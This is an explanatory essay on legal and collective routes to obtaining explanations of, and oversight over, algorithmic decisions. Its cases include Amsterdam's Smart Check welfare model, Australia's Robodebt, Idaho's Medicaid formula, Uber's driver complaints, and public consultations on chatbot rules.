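French law combines an individual right with a duty to the public. An authority that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must tell her so. If she asks, it must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, where they came from, and how it weighted them in her case. This applies even if an official made the final decision. All but the smallest authorities must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use to make decisions about individuals. Anyone can read these rules, including a journalist or a resident of district B.

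A dispute over university admissions showed the difference between the two duties. UNEF, a students' union, asked universities for the algorithms they used to sort applicants. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2019 that only applicants could request them. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted that restriction, but ruled that every institution must publish a report after admissions close, describing its criteria and how far it used an algorithm. The report comes too late to help that year's applicants, but the next year's applicants can read it.

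Residents of district A would also need to know how many innocent people the model flags in each district, which this kind of publication would not reveal. French law also lets authorities withhold information if disclosing it would hinder the detection of offences, and an office could cite this exception to keep a fraud model secret.

### What workers' representatives can demand

Spain's 2021 "riders' law" is best known for presuming that food-delivery riders are employees. It also requires employers in every industry to tell works councils, which employees elect to represent them, about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal. A council is entitled to this information even if no worker has been harmed or has complained, but the law does not entitle it to figures on how the algorithm treats different groups, or to a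 veto.

Knowing the rule can be enough to reveal a problem. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes an Italian case about the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A court in Bologna ruled this unlawful in 2020. The system treated every absence alike, much as the fraud model treats every move alike. A union that learned the rule in advance would have seen at once that it penalized strikers.

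The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. A platform must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems it uses to monitor them or make decisions about them, what the main parameters are, and on what grounds it suspends accounts or refuses payment. Workers get a concise account of the systems that affect them directly and can ask for more, while representatives get the full account without asking. The platform must also consult representatives before changing its systems and involve them in evaluating, at least every two years, how the systems' decisions affect workers.

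The directive partly addresses Pamuk's worry about dependence on experts. Representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert, within reason. Self-employed people benefit less, because their representatives can use the rights to information that concern personal data but not the right to consultation, which is for employees. Whether a courier's union can discuss a new pay algorithm before the platform starts using it may therefore depend on whether the courier is legally an employee, which platforms often deny.

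Few workers can use any of this yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so in time, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and reports that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law.

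Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires any employer, before using a high-risk AI system at work, to tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. This entitles them to notice rather than an explanation, though a union that knows a system exists can start asking how it works.

### Enforcing individual rights together

Groups without rights of their own can sometimes enforce their members' rights together. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for her. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, sued Meta this way in a case described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the Court of Justice allowed the suit in 2022. Taylor Wessing's *Consumer protection associations should also be authorised to sue*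 (2024) explains that an adviser to the Court later argued in the same case that failing to give people the information the GDPR requires can be sufficient grounds for such an action. The Court agreed in July 2024.

The most successful collective complaint so far about automated decisions was against Uber. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's announcement *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the three fines that followed.

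| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failing to inform drivers |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Transferring personal data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €825 million | Deactivating accounts with no human involvement |

*Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m* reports that Uber told Just Auto it would appeal against the latest fine and that the regulator had examined policies Uber dropped years ago. The complaint shows that a small group can start a very large case. But the drivers waited six years for the decision on deactivations, the money goes to the Dutch state, and less than 1% of the total was for failing to inform people.

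Compensation is harder to obtain. The collective claim over Uber's pay algorithm, mentioned earlier, covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner. Worker Info Exchange International alleges unlawful automated decision-making and seeks damages and an order to stop it. It filed the claim under a Dutch law that lets an organisation seek damages for a whole group, including people who have never contacted it. Organisations have brought many privacy cases under that law, but none had reached a hearing on the substance by December 2025, according to CMS's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirms the Netherlands as a key jurisdiction* (2025).

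A case against Amazon, covering about five million Dutch account holders, could decide whether this route remains available. The Rotterdam court has asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR lets an organisation claim damages for people who have not authorised it (*Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has paused the GDPR part of a similar claim against TikTok until the Court of Justice answers. If the answer is no, organisations will have to sign people up first, which is feasible for drivers who share a union but very hard for people grouped together only by an algorithm.

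### What the AI Act's new timetable delays

The EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and postpones parts of it. It came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or benefit claims, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

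Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the duty to notify workers under Article 26(7) and the impact assessments under Article 27, so both are delayed.

It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, because that article is in a later chapter and was originally due to apply in August 2026. A claimant could argue that she can already use it. The welfare office could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the section 1 rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The office's argument seems stronger, so until December 2027 a claimant would be safer relying on the GDPR, which the delay does not affect.

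| Right | Who can use it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person subject to the decision | Now |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person subject to the decision | Uncertain before 2 December 2027 |
| French duty to publish rules | Anyone | Now |
| Spanish duty to inform | Works councils | Now |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | Once national law is in place, as in four states so far |
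| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Affected workers and their representatives | 2 December 2027 |

### The American approach starts with the numbers

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, although lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons. Its civil rights law instead limits disparate impact, which is the disproportionate harm a neutral-looking rule does to a group. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer may not use a rule that disproportionately harms people of one race or sex, for example, unless the business needs it.

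*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) explains the "80% rule" that US agencies use as a first test for discrimination. The rule divides one group's success rate by another's, and a result below 0.8 suggests discrimination. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4. In the fraud example, 70% of claimants in district A and 90% in district B avoid a flag. The ratio is 0.78, so the model would narrowly fail the test if the law protected districts and the test applied to welfare.

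The federal guidelines behind this rule also tell employers to keep records of how their selection methods affect each race, sex and ethnic group. An American employer may therefore have the kind of table that the residents of district A lack, but it has to show the records to government inspectors, not to the public.

People who sue still need an explanation. According to Kirat and colleagues, US courts expect them to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, support the claim with compelling statistics, and show that the employer refused a less harmful alternative. When an algorithm is opaque, outsiders can rarely identify the practice unless the court orders the employer to hand over documents.

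European courts require less at this stage. In 1989, the Court of Justice decided a case that a Danish union had brought against the company Danfoss, whose pay system was so opaque that nobody could tell why women earned less on average than men. The court ruled that, because of this opacity, the union only had to show the difference in average pay, and the employer then had to prove that the system was not discriminatory.

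American protection has also weakened since Kirat and colleagues wrote. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves more enforcement to private lawsuits. People who have moved house are not a protected group in the US or Europe, so flagged claimants would have to show that the rule mainly affects a group that is protected, such as an ethnic minority.

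### Does a group need a right of its own?

There is a reasonable case that groups don't need a new right to an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, each person has a strong right to one, and Article 80 lets an organisation enforce that right for many people at once. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that drivers' coordinated requests for data were an abuse, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*. It also ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithm's decisions. When Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records. On this view, people mainly need money and faster regulators, and a new right would be worth little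 without them. The slow progress of the Platform Work Directive lends this argument some support.

But a representative who enforces individual rights can obtain only what those rights cover. The tenants' union could collect an explanation for every flagged claimant in district A and still have no figures for district B. The drivers' complaint about deactivation succeeded because every driver's case involved the same fault, a decision no human had reviewed. In district A, each decision may be lawful on its own, and the problem appears only when the districts are compared. Pooled access requests could supply only part of that comparison.

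Some groups can also get funding for a claim more easily than others. A commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the claim over Uber's pay algorithm, Litigation Finance Insider reports. Investors can hope for a share of the damages when hundreds of thousands of drivers have lost income, but they have no such reason to fund a few hundred claimants who want a table of flag rates.

Deciding who should hold a collective right is the hardest part. Employees elect their works councils, so a company knows whom it has to inform. Benefit claimants have no elected representatives, and an office that could choose who speaks for them might pick a friendly charity. The French solution avoids this problem because authorities must publish their rules for everyone. For claimants, it would make sense to extend that duty to results, so that an office had to publish how often its model flagged innocent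 people in each district. An organisation that suspected a pattern the published figures did not show could then ask for a further breakdown, and a regulator would decide disputes about privacy or cheating.

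## How can a community's findings change a system?

Suppose a law gives the residents of district A their table, and it shows that the fraud model flags innocent people there 3.5 times as often as in district B. The model will keep doing so until someone with oversight of it intervenes. Oversight is the power to check a system's behaviour and have it corrected, limited or stopped.

### Five steps from explanation to oversight

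The residents would have to take five steps to get from the table to a better model:

1. They learn how the model treats them.
2. They form a claim, such as that the office should stop counting moves the council ordered.
3. They reach someone with authority over the model, such as the head of the welfare office, a regulator or a judge.
4. That person changes the model, or refuses and gives reasons that the residents can dispute.
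5. They check the result.

The last step is easy to forget. If the office stopped counting council-ordered moves but began counting new tenancy agreements, it would flag many of the same people. The community could see this from new figures for both districts, but not from a letter saying the problem was fixed.

A community can get stuck at any step. Twitter's users got the company to remove its cropping algorithm, whereas San José's residents made clear claims about the city's cameras, but a newspaper probably brought about most of the change. People may also make a claim long before they have figures to support it, as benefit recipients did in Amsterdam.

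### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, from Lighthouse Reports, introduces the newsroom's 2025 investigation of the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), explains that caseworkers had been choosing which applications to send to investigators. Investigators could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong.

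The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and have a higher share of them find real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

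Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The city therefore chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows how each input affects the score. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

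The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with this data. The city admitted that its staff had used some subjective judgement when labelling cases as worth investigating, and more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

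### Four ways to measure the same bias

The city tested whether the model made mistakes equally often for different groups, but there are several ways to count mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
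| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was less fair to Dutch applicants by the last measure, because a larger share of its flags against them were mistakes. It was less fair to non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The measures give different results because the groups differed in the share of people who needed investigating. The percentages imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When groups differ this way, making them equal by one measure generally makes them unequal by another.

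Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure makes the gap look small. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant wrongly. The difference is 70% if only people who had done nothing to justify an investigation are counted, as in the flag rates for districts A and B. Applicants might well have preferred that comparison, since an honest person could use it to compare her risk with that of an honest person in another group.

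### What the benefit recipients said

In late 2021 city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. They explained its purpose, its data and their analysis of bias, then answered questions. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but in March 2022, after two more meetings, the Participation Council advised the city to stop.

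openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth were discriminatory.
- The city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The second objection was about proportion. The council wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would be scoring everyone to find very few people. Better accuracy could only partly answer this objection, because the model would still have to process every applicant's data.

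The city acted on part of the advice by reducing the number of variables and removing age, but it kept developing the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for claimants since the 1970s, said they had wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. That was a reasonable question, and in March 2022 the city could not yet answer it with results from real applications.

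### How the bias changed direction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among people who had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among people who had not needed investigating. This weakened the link between error and a foreign background in the training data. In tests, the gap between nationalities nearly disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

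Reweighting helped only the groups the developers had chosen. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also changed direction.

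| Method | Nationality group more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the score needed to flag someone. The training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life, so it is not surprising that the model flagged too many people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

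The city's website, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the same pilot more favourably. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight on accuracy because it comes with detailed figures and published code, while the website gives no numbers. On bias, both accounts could be right. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in six. The real rates may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

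### Did the objections or the pilot stop Smart Check?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but it could not rule out that the model discriminated. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Council members accepted the decision in April 2024.

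The pilot results directly caused the city to stop. The Participation Council had asked it to stop 20 months earlier, but the city had gone ahead. If the pilot had shown that the model was accurate, with no sign of bias, the objections about privacy and proportion would probably not have ended the project. But the benefit recipients definitely changed which facts the model used.

They may also have had an indirect influence. By the time the results came in, the city's own advisers had publicly warned it about discrimination, and ignoring them would have been politically damaging. De Zwart had repeated the warning in early November, when he recommended ending the project. Lighthouse Reports also mentions mounting political pressure. But elected council members had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them instead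 of asking them to decide. The pressure therefore came late, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

In January 2024, soon after the model ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council. According to the decision, published by the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city promised a new system and said it would consult organisations representing benefit recipients in the meantime. The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check, but the body that had objected was no longer there to check what replaced the model.

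The city replaced the model with the old process, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that caseworkers discriminated and said the claimants had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Claimants who opposed the model had good grounds, but stopping it did not give them fair treatment.

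The city's public register shows why people need to check results for themselves. Before the pilot, the city wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, still lists this as an advantage. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but does not mention that the pilot failed.

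The investigation also shows a practical way to get group figures without releasing personal files. European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's answers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the tenants' union could ask for the same arrangement to compare districts A and B.

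People may still reject such a system after seeing the figures. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal made benefit recipients only slightly more trusting of AI and did not overcome their basic opposition to it. An office should therefore respond to people who say "do not use this" as well as to those who say "make this fairer".

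### One rule behind 433,000 debts

Anyone who knew the rule could have found the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme from a single case, whereas Smart Check's faults appeared only in comparisons between groups. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The records gave income over a longer period, usually a year, but benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. The system divided the total evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

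Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income during those 13 fortnights. The system spreads her annual income of A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If each dollar of income reduces her benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates a debt of A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

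The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the government then invited the person to prove she had not under-reported her income, and demanded repayment if she could not. She might have had to find payslips from years earlier, since the scheme went back as far as 2010. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) observes that officials should have known averaging was unreliable, because many people on benefits have casual or irregular work.

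The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people successfully challenged their debts before a tribunal, which had authority over individual debts but not over the rule used to calculate them. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it.

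### An overseer who received false information

After heavy public criticism of Robodebt in late 2016, the government paused the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another official misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer either official to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence.

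The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that officials told the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice concerned a different proposal. It also found that they withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was untrue. An overseer therefore needs the original documents and the power to demand them, because a summary written by the organisation under investigation may leave out important evidence.

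Courts eventually succeeded where the Ombudsman had failed. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, warned that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November. Eight days later, in a separate test case, the government conceded that the averaging process behind Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that the government had also charged Amato a penalty fee and taken her tax refund.

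### Why the first settlement was not the last

In 2021 the class action produced a settlement of A$112 million, on top of the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The class had about 648,000 members, but about 202,000 of them received no financial benefit, mostly because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and other evidence. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and suggested a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

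The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, obtained thousands of internal documents and questioned officials in public. Its evidence allowed the claimants to appeal and to add a claim of misfeasance in public office (knowing or reckless abuse of power by officials). In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia set aside the earlier settlement and approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative's death connected to a Robodebt.

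Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement. If all of them qualify, they will receive an average of roughly A$3,500 after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million commission. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

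The two settlements show the value of explaining who knew what. By 2021 the averaging rule was public knowledge, which was enough to get the debts cancelled. The larger compensation came only after an inquiry revealed how officials had kept the rule in place.

### Idaho's secret budgets

In Idaho, people with disabilities had to go to court to find out how the state calculated their support budgets. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for health and care services for people on low incomes, gave each adult with a developmental disability an annual budget for support at home and in the community. In 2011 the state began calculating these budgets with a new formula. Some people's budgets fell by as much as 30%, according to Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho. When they asked why, the state refused to reveal the formula and called it a trade secret.

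The group's lawyers filed *K.W. v. Armstrong* in January 2012, and it became a class action for about 4,000 people. A judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, which was a spreadsheet. The court also restored people's earlier budgets while the case continued. An appeals court upheld that order in 2015 because the state's letters had not properly explained the cuts.

The disclosure gave the claimants' experts something to test. Eppink said the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because of errors and implausible entries, then built the formula from the rest. The state's own tests had found differences between regions of Idaho that nobody could explain. Someone who had only their own unexplained budget could not have discovered either problem.

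In March 2016 the court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. Under a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new formula and involve people with disabilities in designing it. Their lawyers could return to court if the state broke its promises.

| | Smart Check | Robodebt | *K.W. v. Armstrong* |
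|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | About 4,000 people |
| What outsiders obtained | Several versions of the model, and error figures by group | The averaging rule, then the legal advice about it | The formula and the data behind it |
| Who could order a change | The alderman and city council | Ministers and courts | A federal court |
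| Remedy | The city abandoned the model | Cancelled debts, refunds and compensation | Restored budgets and a new formula |
| Delay | 20 months from the claimants' advice to the decision to stop | Over four years from launch to the end of averaging | Four years from lawsuit to ruling |

Courts could act in Australia and Idaho because, in each place, every decision relied on the same faulty rule, which clearly violated a legal standard. They would have had more trouble with Smart Check, which was fair by one measure and unfair by another. District A falls between these cases. Its residents can point to one rule, that the model flags recent movers, but they need the figures to show that the rule affects them unfairly. Their claim would be strongest if they cited both the rule and the figures and asked for a specific change to the rule.

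The delays also show why a community should ask for temporary protection early. The Idaho claimants waited four years for a ruling, but they had their earlier budgets back while they waited. Australians had to pay debts they did not owe while the dispute continued.

### Asking the public which rules a chatbot should follow

With a general-purpose language model, it is less clear whom a community should approach. The welfare office can change the instructions it gives its chatbot, but only the provider can retrain the underlying model. Two providers have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow.

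In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers combined the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a small model to follow it. About half of the public's list overlapped with the one Anthropic had written, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. In tests, the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed about equally well on language and mathematics.

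The experiment had a small effect on products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. The participants did not make that decision, and Anthropic was free to ignore the rest of their list.

OpenAI tried a different method in 2025, in a project called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked several possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they did not, staff drafted changes to it, then adopted some, postponed some and rejected others.

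OpenAI also published reasons for its refusals, as the fourth step requires. For example, participants would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people than the Model Spec permits, but the company declined to make that change because of the risk of mass political targeting. Because OpenAI gave its reason, critics can dispute whether the risk is as serious as the company believes.

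Both projects were better at finding broad agreement than problems that affect few people. A sample of 1,000 people in 19 countries averages about 53 people per country, and those 53 might include nobody who speaks a particular dialect. Methods that select widely supported statements can also miss a complaint that most participants have never had reason to make.

### Checking whether the model follows the rules

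Consulting people shows which rules they want, but not whether a model follows them. Suppose 95% of claimants agree that the welfare office's chatbot should give equally good answers to people who write in dialect, and the provider adds this to its published rules. The residents then send their 200 matched questions again and find that people who write in dialect still get worse advice about appeals, by the same margin as before.

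The consultation was still useful because the residents can now quote the provider's commitment. Before it adopted the rule, the provider could have said that it had never promised equal answers. To hold the provider to the rule, the residents need permission to test the chatbot, a contact who must reply, and a chance to repeat the test after each update. Tools for reading a model's internal activity may help find the cause of the gap, but the residents can show that the gap exists without them.

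A community could adapt MonitrLLM, a 2026 browser extension for reporting failed conversations, so that users report whether each answer followed a particular published rule. In the trial, students instead judged ChatGPT by whether it had met their own needs. Researchers analysed their reports, but OpenAI had not committed to acting on them.

Several 2026 audits of dialect bias tested many models more systematically, using matched texts. Researchers chose the questions and measures, and no provider had agreed in advance to respond. A community could reuse these methods with questions from its own members, but it would still have to persuade someone to act on the answers.

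The welfare office is better placed than the residents to demand a response because it pays for the chatbot. Its contract could require the provider to investigate a documented failure by a fixed date, and either correct it or explain in writing why not. The office could also promise to stop using the chatbot for questions about appeals until the residents had repeated their test. That would give the residents some of the protection the Idaho claimants got from a court, without a lawsuit.
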